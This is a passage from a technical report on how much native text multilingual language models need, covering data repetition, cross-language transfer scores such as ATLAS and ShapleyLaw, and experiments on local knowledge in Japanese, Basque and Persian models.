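A model can realistically make ten passes over a language's available text during training. Longpre and colleagues trained their broadest models on a trillion tokens, of which 0.72%, or about 7.2 billion, were Swahili. That equals about nine passes over the Swahili text in MADLAD-400.

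Using repeated text in place of new text affects loss less than it affects effective data. With λ = 1/16 and β = 0.41, the data term after ten passes over 1 billion tokens is only about 10% higher than with 10 billion fresh tokens. A developer with little text can therefore make up for much of the shortage by repeating what they have, up to a point. Beyond that point only new text helps. It helps a lot because the model can go through it many times too, so each new token raises the maximum effective data by 17 tokens.

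Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues support the first part of this curve. The researchers trained two models of 8.7 billion parameters, one on 178 billion different tokens and the other on 44 billion tokens repeated four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. They found that repeating the data brought worthwhile gains up to around 16 passes and very little after that.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compared formulas of this kind with the measured losses of models of several sizes and found that the formulas predicted too low a loss after many passes, especially for models that were large relative to their unique text. Each further pass also did more damage than the last. According to S(D; U), an extra pass is at worst useless, but if the damage keeps growing, extra passes eventually make the model worse, so a developer needs to know how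 many passes to make before stopping.

The best number of passes also seems to depend on model size and training budget, according to several 2026 studies reviewed in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026). In one, Li and colleagues found that larger models do best with slightly more repetition when training grows in proportion to model size. A small trial can therefore mislead a developer planning a large model. If the trial goes through a Swahili corpus once and the full run goes through it twenty times, the trial will make the corpus look more useful than it is.

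The amount of text may also affect how many times it can usefully be repeated. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) derives this effect for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If it holds for language models, a λ of 1/16 is too optimistic for a language with a few million tokens, since Muennighoff and colleagues worked with tens of billions. *ATLAS* uses the same λ for all its sources of text, so it would not capture such a difference.

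Better training methods could partly offset this. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models, which learn to restore masked text instead of predicting the next token, do better than standard models when data is scarce. Longpre and colleagues observed that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, made a notable difference only in lower-resource languages with repeated text.

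### Why token counts are not comparable across languages

In the scaling law, D is the number of tokens, but a million tokens hold more content in some languages than in others. Sizes in megabytes have the same problem, because the usual text encoding uses one byte for most Latin letters and three for a Hindi or Tibetan character. Languages also differ in how many letters they need to express the same thing.

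*A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett et al., 2024) defines a language's byte premium as the number of bytes needed to express some content in that language, divided by the number needed for comparable content in a reference language. It uses English as the reference and estimates the premiums from texts that exist in many languages. Dividing one language's premium by another's gives the byte ratio between those two languages.

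Languages can differ greatly in how many bytes they need to express the same content. *Goldfish* (2024), a set of single-language models covering 350 languages, lists a byte premium of 3.26 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, and 0.90 for Pohnpeian, a language of Micronesia. Ten megabytes of Dzongkha therefore contain about the same amount of content as 3.1 megabytes of English, and ten megabytes of Pohnpeian about the same as 11.1 megabytes of English.

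Counting tokens does not solve the problem, because the count depends on the tokenizer. *Goldfish* lists Kaqchikel, a Mayan language of Guatemala, at 8.5 megabytes and 4.2 million tokens, and Pohnpeian at 7.0 megabytes and 1.4 million tokens. Kaqchikel therefore has 2.4 times as many tokens per megabyte. A contract or law that set a minimum in gigabytes or tokens would require different amounts of content from different languages.

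Corpora of the same size also vary in quality. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) examined 13 languages to study why models often get worse at a language when they learn many at once. It attributes many of these losses to poor or badly composed data, which developers can correct, rather than to a basic limit on model capacity. When a model performs badly in a language, selecting better from the existing text may therefore help more than adding new text.

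### Languages with gigabytes or megabytes

The fitted laws show roughly how much a shortage of text raises a model's loss. After one pass over all the MADLAD-400 text in each language, the data term is about 0.03 for English, 0.42 for Hindi and 1.2 for Swahili. The Swahili figure is probably too high, because its fit has E at zero and so counts the unavoidable loss as part of the other terms. Even so, more text would hardly lower an English model's average loss but could lower it substantially for Hindi and Swahili models.

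Most African languages have far less text than Swahili. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), by the South African research group Data Science for Social Impact, reports that only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl are in an African language, although Africa has more than 2,000 languages. The shortage is partly a problem of finding and labelling text. Common Crawl recognises only 28 African languages, and the group found that most of the continent's data was mislabelled, uncrawled or never online. Developers can therefore sometimes get more native text by searching more carefully for what already exists.

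Some of the smallest corpora in *Goldfish* are for widely spoken languages. Kikuyu, which millions of Kenyans speak, has 8.4 megabytes of text, roughly the length of fifteen novels. Levantine Arabic, the everyday speech of tens of millions of people, has 7.1 megabytes. Its speakers do most of their formal writing in Standard Arabic, which has plenty of text. *Goldfish* lists only 9.0 megabytes of Tamil in Latin letters, although far more Tamil exists in its own script. A language with a lot of text can have very little in the dialect or spelling that people use in casual messages.

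The Swahili law suggests how much harder it is to learn from such a corpus. Kikuyu is related to Swahili and has about 1/320 as many tokens. If it followed the same curve, its data term after one pass would be about 4.5 times as large as Swahili's. Repeating the text up to the ceiling of 17 times its size would lower this to about 2.1 times. Both figures are extrapolations far outside the range of text amounts used to fit the Swahili law, and the damage from repetition would probably make the second figure higher.

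With so little text, it is hard even to tell how well a model has learned. Longpre and colleagues needed about 20 million tokens of unseen text to get stable measurements of loss, while *Goldfish* has 2.4 million tokens of Kikuyu in total. For languages with little text, Longpre and colleagues set aside 20% for testing, which leaves less for training and still gives a noisier result.

### Whether there is a minimum

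The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which promotes a more multilingual internet, set up a working group to define a "Minimum Viable Dataset" and announced its report in July 2026. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* gives no minimum number of tokens. It presents a "flexible framework" that helps communities assess how well AI represents their language, choose the tools they want and identify the data those tools require. It also warns that AI can translate a language without representing its speakers' culture and knowledge, and that communities need control over their data.

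The group had planned something closer to a set of minimums. CODI's *Towards an equitable cultural and linguistic representation and participation* lists among its aims a series of dataset tiers, each with criteria tied to practical uses. In February 2026 the group was still trying to align a six-tier model with a three-tier one (Vergnolle, 2026, *CODI MVD WG Meeting#13 minutes*). At the end of May, Vergnolle, who supports the group at CODI, asked its members to decide whether the tiers should assess a language's current situation or be "target minimum thresholds needed to unlock certain AI capability" (Vergnolle, 2026, *Please review MVD Final Report v4 by 03 June 2026*).

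The scaling law offers no natural place for such a threshold. Loss falls smoothly as text increases, and no particular amount separates failure from success. A minimum appears only when someone chooses a target loss L* and a model size. Solving the law for D then gives

D_min = [B / (L* − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β).

The fitted law predicts a loss of about 1.04 for a Hindi model with 2 billion parameters trained once through the 7.9 billion Hindi tokens in MADLAD-400. Reaching 0.9 would take about 22 billion unrepeated tokens, 0.8 about 70 billion and 0.7 more than 500 billion. The model's size would keep its loss above about 0.62 however much Hindi text it was trained on. These figures are only illustrative, since small errors in the law's constants change them considerably, but they show how strongly the minimum amount of text depends on the target loss.

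It is therefore sensible for CODI to tie tiers to uses. Errors matter less in a tool for searching old newspapers than in one that explains how to take a medicine. But to turn the tiers into amounts of text, researchers would have to decide which test score is good enough for each use, then train models on different amounts of text to find out how much is needed to reach it. These amounts would also change as developers find ways to train better models on the same text.

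Users may still experience something like a threshold. Suppose an answer is useful only if the model gets ten tokens in a row right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 80% to 90%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 11% to 35%, and at 95% it reaches 60%. A model can go from nearly useless to fairly reliable while its loss declines gradually. If a benchmark score jumps after a developer adds local text, the jump is therefore weak evidence that the developer has reached a general minimum amount of text, because a test that gave partial credit might have shown steady progress.

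These calculations all apply to models that learn from a single language, but commercial models learn from many. MADLAD-400 has about 3,600 times as much English text as Swahili, yet Claude Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Swahili as in English on translated exam questions. Anthropic may have found much more Swahili text than MADLAD-400 contains, but hardly enough to close a gap that large. The model probably learned much of what it needs for those questions from text in other languages.

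## How far text in other languages replaces native text

Some of what a model learns from English text can also help it with Swahili, because the two languages share some tokens and the model represents both languages partly in the same way internally.

### Shared tokens and shared representations

Most models use one tokenizer for all their languages, so names, numbers, punctuation and loanwords often become the same tokens in several languages. When training on English text changes how a model handles the token for "Batman", it also changes how the model handles "Batman" in Spanish text.

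Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, tested how much this matters with 24 small models, each trained on English and one other language. They controlled which tokens the two languages shared by giving every other token a separate number in the second language, which changed neither the text nor how it was split into tokens. They then fine-tuned each model, in English only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the second language. Guessing would get about 33%.

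| Second language | All natural overlap | Only tokens with similar meanings | Only tokens with different meanings | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, most of the models did little better than chance in the second language. Sharing tokens helped in every language, even when the tokens had different meanings. In Spanish and German, tokens with similar meanings and tokens with different meanings helped about equally. In the other four languages, tokens with similar meanings helped more, although they made up only 10–20% of the text. In Chinese and Arabic, many of these tokens were English words that people mix into their writing.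 A shared alphabet did not guarantee success, since the models did worse in Turkish and Swahili, which use the Latin alphabet, than in Chinese.

These models had only 85 million parameters outside their token tables, and larger ones may need fewer shared tokens to connect two languages. But a different kind of test supports the same conclusion. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) found that Dutch–English models predict words spelled the same in both languages more easily than comparable words that exist in only one, if the languages share the tokens for those words. The effect disappeared when the languages shared only tokens for names and punctuation.

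Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, provides evidence that languages share representations. One of its tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a plural noun. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Brinkmann and colleagues, who found features for grammatical concepts that several languages share and confirmed, by intervening on these features, that the model uses them. The paper also cites work suggesting that models pass text in different languages through a common internal space, so what a model learns there from English could be useful in Swahili.

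The sharing is only partial. The same 2026 paper found that features that look alike in two languages are not always interchangeable. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found features that belong to a single language, mainly in a model's middle to late layers, and showed that these features affect its output. A model could therefore learn much of what it expresses in Swahili from English text and still need native text to learn how Swahili speakers would put it.

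### What a foreign token is worth

In the *ATLAS* formula for effective data, the weight τ measures how much text in one language helps a model learn another. If Spanish had a τ of 0.2 for Catalan, 10 billion Spanish tokens would help a Catalan model as much as 2 billion Catalan ones. A weight of 1 would mean that Spanish text helped as much as Catalan text, and a negative weight would mean that it made the model worse.

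Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss in a target language. It gives separate weights to the three languages that appeared most often alongside that language in their training mixtures, and one common weight to all the rest. With native text alone, the formula explained about 70% of the variation in the losses of multilingual models it had not been fitted to. Counting foreign text raised this to 98%. The separate weights helped most with unfamiliar mixtures of languages, where they raised the figure from 66% to 82%. So the choice of foreign languages matters as well as the amount of foreign text.

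Even a small weight could matter to a low-resource language. If λ is 1/16, the 770 million Swahili tokens in MADLAD-400 can never count for more than about 13 billion tokens, however many times the model trains on them. If English had a hypothetical weight of 0.01 for Swahili, one pass over the collection's 2.8 trillion English tokens would add the equivalent of 28 billion Swahili tokens. This calculation assumes that the last English token helps as much as the first.

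*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than 10,000 small models trained for 252 languages. It expresses the effect of foreign text as the amount of extra native text that would have changed the loss equally. For languages with 1 million native tokens, adding 100 million tokens from ten similar languages helped about as much as adding 330,000 native tokens, or one native token for every 300 foreign ones. Adding a billion foreign tokens helped less, about as much as adding 220,000 native ones. Text from ten dissimilar languages also helped less than text from ten similar ones.

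For languages with a billion native tokens, adding a billion tokens of foreign text did about as much harm as removing 63% of the native text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality, in which languages compete for a model's limited number of parameters. The largest models that Chang and colleagues trained had only about 45 million parameters, so these figures probably overstate the harm in the much larger models that companies use.

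### The Bilingual Transfer Score

Longpre and colleagues measured transfer between individual languages in models with 2 billion parameters. They trained one model only on the target language, for 42 billion tokens, and noted its loss. They then trained a second model of the same size on equal parts of the target language and a source language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The Bilingual Transfer Score is

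BTS = (2 × d_mono − d_bi) / d_mono,

where d_mono is the number of tokens for the single-language model and d_bi the total for the bilingual one.

Suppose the bilingual model needs 70 billion tokens. Its score is (84 − 70)/42, or +0.33. Half of the 70 billion tokens are native, so the model needs 35 billion native tokens instead of 42 billion. The 35 billion foreign tokens therefore replace 7 billion native ones, or one native token for every five foreign tokens. In general, the share of native text replaced is half the score.

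| Score | Total tokens in the bilingual model | Native tokens among them | Compared with 42 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.00 | 42 billion | 21 billion | 21 billion fewer |
| +0.33 | 70 billion | 35 billion | 7 billion fewer |
| 0 | 84 billion | 42 billion | no difference |
| −0.23 | 93.7 billion | 46.8 billion | 4.8 billion more |
| −0.39 | 100.4 billion | 50.2 billion | 8.2 billion more |

These figures count every token the model processes, including repeats. MADLAD-400 has 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi, so a Hindi model that trains on 42 billion goes through the text more than five times. A saving of 7 billion Hindi tokens would then be most of one pass through the same text, not 7 billion tokens of new writing.

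The published scores also may not convert into tokens in this way. Longpre and colleagues call the scores in their chart "normalized" but define no step beyond the division by d_mono. The averages they report are well below zero, so they can't have rescaled the whole set to average zero, but they may have rescaled it in some other way. Mozilla Data Collective's downloadable version, *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026), explains only that higher scores indicate greater synergy. The ranking of source languages is therefore safer to use than the amounts of text in the table above, which hold only if dividing by d_mono was the only normalisation step.

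Most of the scores are also predictions. The full matrix covers all 1,444 combinations of 38 languages, but Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 to 90 of them directly, using ten languages with a fair amount of text, such as English, Japanese and Hindi. For the rest, they further trained a multilingual model on one language at a time and recorded how its loss changed in every language. They then used a statistical model to estimate the transfer scores from these changes. It explained 85% of the variation in measured pairs not used to fit it. That is a good result, but no such test exists for languages with much less text than Hindi, which most need a substitute for native text.

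### Which languages help which

English is the most widely useful source language. It is among the five best sources for 19 of the 30 target languages in the main version of the matrix, followed by French with 16, Spanish with 13 and Hebrew with 11. Longpre and colleagues suggest that English, French and Spanish help so many languages because their web text is plentiful, varied and good. If so, the advantage of English comes partly from its web text rather than from the language itself, and a better collection of Hindi or Indonesian text might help neighbouring languages more than the present one does.

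Text in one language also helps a model with closely related languages. This happens among Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, and between Indonesian and Malay. Norwegian benefits most from Swedish and German text, and Arabic from Hebrew text.

A shared script is the best predictor of transfer. Pairs of languages with the same script average a score of −0.23, and pairs with different scripts −0.39. If the scores convert as in the table, this difference amounts to about 3.4 billion native tokens out of 42 billion, or 8%. A shared language family also helps, but less. Longpre and colleagues conclude that shared tokens are a main cause of transfer, which agrees with the experiments of Kallini and colleagues. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) concludes that how models represent languages depends more on script than on linguistic structure.

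In Chang and colleagues' models, by contrast, similar grammar accounted for 24.2% of the variation in how well a mixture of languages worked, and adding vocabulary overlap and geographic distance raised this only to 26.4%. Both findings may be right if a model needs some shared tokens but gains little from more of them. Kallini and colleagues saw the largest drop when they removed every shared token, which never happens with an ordinary tokenizer. The effect of script in *ATLAS* may also partly reflect other differences between languages, since many of those in Latin script are European and have good web text.

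Transfer is often one-sided, so a developer who knows that one language helps another can't assume the reverse. Across all language pairs, the transfer score in one direction is almost unrelated to the score in the other (a correlation of −0.11). French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi do not. Multilingual training raises the computing needed to reach a given loss more in English than in the other languages that Longpre and colleagues compared.

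### What the negative averages mean

An average of −0.23 means that the typical bilingual model needed more native text than the single-language model did, even when the source language used the same script. At that size and length of training, adding foreign text made the model slightly worse at predicting the target language. This suggests that English text can't simply replace, say, Vietnamese text when Vietnamese text is plentiful.

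A developer with little native text may still benefit from adding foreign text. The single-language models in the measured pairs mostly had fresh text to learn from, but a developer who has already used all the available Yoruba several times has to choose between foreign text and another pass over the same Yoruba, which may be worth almost nothing. The clearly negative scores for Urdu and Pashto with every other language in the matrix don't establish that they are best trained alone, because those scores are predicted and don't show how a model would do with only the Urdu or Pashto text that exists.

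The averages also include many language pairs that no developer would choose, and they depend on the size of the models. The two languages in a bilingual model share 2 billion parameters, the same number the single-language model has for one. Longpre and colleagues found that in larger models, scores for badly matched pairs were closer to zero and scores for well-matched pairs were modestly higher. Longer training barely changed the gap between the two groups.

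### What it takes to add languages

A second formula from *ATLAS* separates the cost of sharing parameters from the benefit of foreign text:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, and D now counts the training tokens in each language. L∞ corresponds to E in the basic scaling law. Longpre and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained on up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each. They found φ = 0.11, so the extra loss from limited model size rises with the number of languages. They also found ψ = −0.04, so the extra loss from limited text falls as the number of languages grows, and each language needs less text of its own.

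A developer who multiplies the number of languages by r can keep the loss in each language unchanged by multiplying the parameters by r^(φ/α) and the total text by r^(1 + ψ/β). With four times as many languages, the option that takes the least computation uses 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, so each language needs about 32% less text. Computation grows with the product of the two factors, to about 3.8 times the original. For twice as many languages, the factors are 1.18 for parameters and 1.66 for total text, and each language needs 17% less text.

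The same exponents imply that going from 4 languages to 50 would halve the text needed in each, provided that the model had about 1.85 times as many parameters. This is the clearest estimate in *ATLAS* of how much native text foreign text can replace. The negative transfer scores seem to conflict with it because they come from bilingual models that had to fit a second language into the same number of parameters, whereas this estimate assumes a larger model.

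The estimate is an average over languages and combinations of languages. The formula counts only the number of languages, so adding Portuguese to a Spanish model has the same predicted effect as adding Korean. It also doesn't account for repetition and assumes equal amounts of text in each language, whereas real collections have thousands of times more English than Swahili.

### Adapting a model or training a new one

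Most regional models get their foreign text indirectly, by starting from a multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch. They took their broadest models, trained on a trillion tokens, and continued pretraining them on one language alone. They also trained new models of the same size on that language from the start.

At 2 billion parameters, the adapted model had the lower loss at first, but the new one overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The adapted model's early advantage came from what it had already learned, partly from native text, since about 14 billion of its original trillion tokens were in each of the larger languages other than English. It is unclear why the new model eventually does better, and Longpre and colleagues offer no explanation.

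Few languages have enough text to reach the crossover. In MADLAD-400, Russian and French do, but training on 144 billion tokens would take 18 passes over the Hindi text and 187 over the Swahili. That much repetition would probably do more harm than good, so the multilingual model is the better start for such languages. The crossover also comes later in larger models. Under the rule fitted by Longpre and colleagues, the compute needed to reach it grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the number of tokens grows as N^0.65. This puts the crossover for a model with 8 billion parameters at roughly 350 to 700 billion tokens. HiTZ had only 4.2 billion tokens of Basque, so starting from Llama was a sound choice.

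The exact figures depend on the starting model. One trained on more text in the language or related languages could move the crossover further out.

### ShapleyLaw, a competing estimate

Other work besides *ATLAS* has measured what one language contributes to another. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, trained two models on text that was half Chinese. Nearly all the rest was Spanish for one model and Japanese for the other. The model trained with Japanese had a substantially lower loss on Chinese, probably because the two languages share many characters and words. The experiment tested an assumption from an earlier scaling law by He, Benhaim and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, that the loss in a language family depends only on that family's share of the training text. Under this assumption, Japanese text could not help with Chinese.

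Cao and colleagues measure such contributions with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. They ask how much the loss in a target language falls when a given source language joins the training mixture, and average the answer over every possible combination of the other languages. For ten languages, this would take 1,023 models, so they approximated the values from a single training run. They then scaled the values so that the most helpful source, normally the target language itself, gets 1 and the others less. The loss in language j is

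L_j = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × Θ_j^(−γ),

where D is the total amount of text and Θ_j is the average of the scaled values, weighted by each language's share of the text. If half the text is Chinese and the other half comes from a language with a value of 0.6 for Chinese, Θ is 0.8. With a value of 0.2, it is 0.6 and the predicted loss is higher.

The formula accurately predicted the loss of models with up to 1.46 billion parameters from values measured in a 50-million-parameter model. In theory it can't hold for unlimited text, because it multiplies even E, the unavoidable part of the loss. It implies that a model trained on half Chinese and half Spanish text would never predict Chinese as well as one trained only on Chinese, even with unlimited text in both.

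Cao and colleagues also used several methods to choose the best mixture of ten languages for a model with 243 million parameters, then trained a model on each mixture. The average loss across languages was 2.41 with ShapleyLaw's mixture, 2.44 with equal shares and 2.54 with the mixture they derived from *ATLAS*. So a method that predicts losses well can still lead to a poor training mixture. However, this is one comparison on a small model, and Cao and colleagues applied the rival method themselves. Researchers agree that foreign text helps and that related languages tend to help more, but their estimates of how much foreign text it takes to replace native text are still too uncertain to plan a large training run around.

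### Why equal loss does not mean equal local knowledge

All these exchange rates are based on loss, the average prediction error over every token in a text. Loss is a good guide to some abilities. Cao and colleagues compared it with scores on tests of everyday reasoning, story endings and what a pronoun refers to. Models with a lower loss in a language almost always scored higher in it, although the relationship was weaker in Japanese. None of these tests covers local facts.

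Loss is a poor guide to whether a model knows facts found only in local sources, because those facts take up so little of the text. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on such a fact. A model that knows the fact gives the right token a probability of 1/2, and one that doesn't gives it 1/1,000. The second model's average loss is higher by only (6.91 − 0.69)/100,000, or about 0.00006. That difference is too small to detect with the scaling laws, and a slight improvement in grammar learned from a related language would outweigh it.

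Two models can have the same loss in Danish even if one was trained on a third less Danish text. English and Swedish text may have made up for the missing Danish in grammar and common vocabulary. But if the missing third included the only pages that mention a village custom, the model would have no other source for it.

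## Which abilities need local text

To find out which abilities depend on local text, some researchers have compared many finished models. Others have added local text to a model's training data, or removed it, and measured what changed.

### Comparing 35 models in Japanese and English

*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on 19 benchmarks in Japanese and English. Some models had learned mostly from English, some had learned mostly from Japanese, some were English models with continued pretraining on 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese, and the rest were multilingual. The team used only models without fine-tuning so that the results would reflect pretraining.

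For several abilities, a model's English score predicts its Japanese score very well. The correlation was 0.91 for academic subjects, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for writing code, where 1 would mean that all the models lie on a straight line. On one set of questions about Japan, however, models that did well in English tended to do slightly worse. Scores for translating from English into Japanese were almost unrelated to scores on the English tests.

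Saito and colleagues used principal component analysis, a simple form of factor analysis, to find the abilities behind these 19 scores. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that differs most between models, then the one that captures the most of the remaining differences, and so on. If models that do well on one test nearly always do well on another, both tests get large weights in the same sum, which suggests that they depend on the same ability.

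One such factor accounted for 65.2% of the variation. Nearly all the tests, including reading comprehension and everyday reasoning in Japanese, had similar weights on it, so it resembles general ability. The next factor accounted for 15.4%, and most of its weight was on three tests: two sets of questions about Japan and English-to-Japanese translation.

Saito and colleagues then compared these factors with the computation spent on each language, which they estimated by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens in that language. General ability rose with English computation (a correlation of 0.92). The Japanese factor rose with Japanese computation (0.78) and correlated only weakly with English computation (0.16). The same factors appeared when they analyzed only the 20 models trained from scratch, so the result does not depend on continued pretraining.

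The method always produces uncorrelated factors, so finding a separate factor proves little. The better evidence is that this factor consists of local knowledge and writing Japanese, and that it rises with the compute spent training on Japanese text. A high correlation does not mean equal scores. If every model lost 20 points when the questions were in Japanese, the correlation could still be 0.98. The English models had probably seen some Japanese too, so the study does not show that a model can do arithmetic in Japanese without any Japanese text.

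In the smaller models, Japanese text also helped with more than local knowledge. Those with continued pretraining on Japanese tended to beat English models on all the Japanese tests except arithmetic and code. The whole comparison is observational, though, and developers who used more Japanese text may also have selected it more carefully. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Adding Basque text

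Experiments in Basque come closer to isolating the effect of local text. *BERTAQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,756 trivia questions written in Basque and translated into English by professionals. About half are local, such as where Julian Retegi, a champion of the ball game pelota, was born. The others are global, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Each question has three options, so random guessing averages 33.3%.

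The table compares Llama 2 with Latxa, which HiTZ made by training Llama 2 further on Basque text, much of it news. It shows the percentage of correct answers for the models with 70 billion parameters.

| Questions | Asked in | Llama 2 | Latxa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | English | 49.15 | 62.61 |
| Global | English | 77.68 | 73.62 |
| Local | Basque | 37.39 | 64.85 |
| Global | Basque | 54.22 | 72.24 |

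Llama 2 evidently learned facts about the Basque Country from Basque text and could use them in English, where its score on local questions rose by 13 points. Better language skills cannot explain that rise, because the model already read English well. Additional training in general cannot explain it either, because the score on global questions in English fell by 4 points. In Basque, both scores rose a great deal because the model also learned to read the questions.

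Smaller models made the same kind of gain but lost more on global questions. The version with 7 billion parameters gained 6 points on local questions in English and lost 11 on global ones.

Etxaniz and colleagues did not train a third model on Spanish or French text about the Basque Country. Such text might have taught the model many of the same facts. The experiment shows that local text supplies local knowledge, but it does not show that the text has to be in Basque.

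A later version of Latxa shows how the effect varies between abilities. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 on about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, along with English instructions and answers that Llama itself had generated, which are unlikely to have taught it new facts. The table gives the original model's scores in Basque and how many points it gained after this training.

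| Test in Basque | 8 billion parameters | Gain | 70 billion parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command of Basque | 34.1 | +18.7 | 43.6 | +24.4 |
| Local questions (BertaQA) | 45.0 | +20.3 | 53.5 | +24.2 |
| Trivia | 45.0 | +16.0 | 62.5 | +11.7 |
| Reading (EusReading) | 49.7 | +9.9 | 72.2 | +6.8 |
| Global questions (BertaQA) | 67.1 | +7.5 | 83.5 | +3.9 |
| Arithmetic | 45.6 | +8.4 | 76.4 | +3.6 |
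| Reading (Belebele) | 73.9 | +6.1 | 89.1 | +1.9 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 50.4 | +6.7 | 68.5 | +0.4 |

The larger model gained mostly in command of the language and local knowledge, much as the Japanese comparison would predict. It barely improved in academic subjects, although it had room to, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.6 on the same test. The smaller model gained at least 6 points in every ability. A small model evidently needs Basque text even to use its mathematical knowledge in Basque, whereas a large one can already do much of that. But the larger model's size did not make up for missing local knowledge, where it gained even more than the smaller one.

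Sainz and colleagues also trained 17 variants of the smaller model with different combinations of starting model, Basque text and instructions. Leaving out the Basque text lowered a variant's average score by up to 12 points when it had no other source of Basque. In a public trial, 1,680 people submitted questions in Basque and compared pairs of answers. They rated the language of the large Latxa model about as highly as that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but preferred the content of GPT-4o's answers. A model can therefore learn to write a low-resource language well from a few billion tokens while remaining weaker in other respects.

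A developer may not need a special dialect collection to improve a model's understanding of a dialect. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026) tested whether models could judge if short stories were physically plausible. In standard Basque, Llama 3.1 picked out the plausible stories slightly more often than Latxa (84.8% against 81.5%), but Latxa did better on two finer measures of its reasoning. In the Western Basque dialect, Latxa did better on every measure, although its corpus came from news sites, Wikipedia and general web crawls. The study did not test whether the model could write in the dialect or understand its slang.

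### Removing Persian text

A model that answers a question correctly in Persian may have learned the fact from Persian or English text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by deleting facts from the Persian training text. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained only on English and code and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, adding some English so that the model would not forget what it had learned.

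They chose 500 facts, such as the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. In 386 of them, the subject is famous around the world. In the other 114, it belongs to the Persian-speaking world. They then trained several copies of the model, each on a different version of the Persian text:

- One copy got the complete text.
- One lost every sentence that mentioned both the subject of a fact and the answer.
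- One lost every sentence that mentioned the subject at all, which removed 8.5% of the text.
- One lost a similar amount of text at random, but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer.

Each test item was a Persian sentence with five possible answers inserted in turn, and the model's answer was the version to which it assigned the highest probability. The four wrong answers were similar to the right one, so if the right answer was an Iranian city, the others were too. This stops a model from succeeding just because it associates Persian names with Iran. The transfer score is the percentage of facts a model answered correctly in English that it also answered correctly in Persian.

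| Persian text in training | Correct in Persian | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2 | 61.6 |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0 | 48.9 |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 32.4 | 39.9 |

Removing random text made no real difference, so the drop from 46.6% to 32.4% came from removing the sentences about the subjects. Removing only the sentences that stated a fact outright had a smaller effect. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model inferred facts from neighbouring sentences, where the subject and the answer appeared separately.

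A transfer score of 39.9% sounds like a good deal of transfer, but much of it is guessing. Random choice among five answers would give 20%, and the model that had seen no Persian got 26%, which Oji and colleagues use as the floor. Suppose the model really carried over a share t of the facts it knew in English and guessed the rest with a 26% success rate. Then

t + (1 − t) × 0.26 = 0.399,

which makes t about 0.19. On this rough estimate, only about one in five of the facts that the model got right in English reached it in Persian without any help from Persian text about the subject.

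Transfer depended heavily on how often English text mentions the subject. It was close to the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached 51% for those with 1 to 10 million. With the complete Persian text, the score for the most-mentioned group was 82%, so Persian text helped even with facts that appear very often in English.

The Persian subjects had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, compared with 196,000 for the world-famous ones. Their transfer score was 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for the others. Oji and colleagues take this as a sign that rare facts hardly transfer, but the model also answered only 21.1% of the Persian facts correctly in English, about what random choice would give. It got 24 facts right in English and six of those right in Persian, which gives the 25.0%. The model had hardly any knowledge of these facts to transfer because the English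 text contained too little about them.

Persian is also a hard case. It shares almost no tokens with English, and Kallini and colleagues found that transfer nearly disappears without shared tokens. Results might be better for a language in the Latin alphabet or with a larger model.

### Teaching a fact in one language and asking in another

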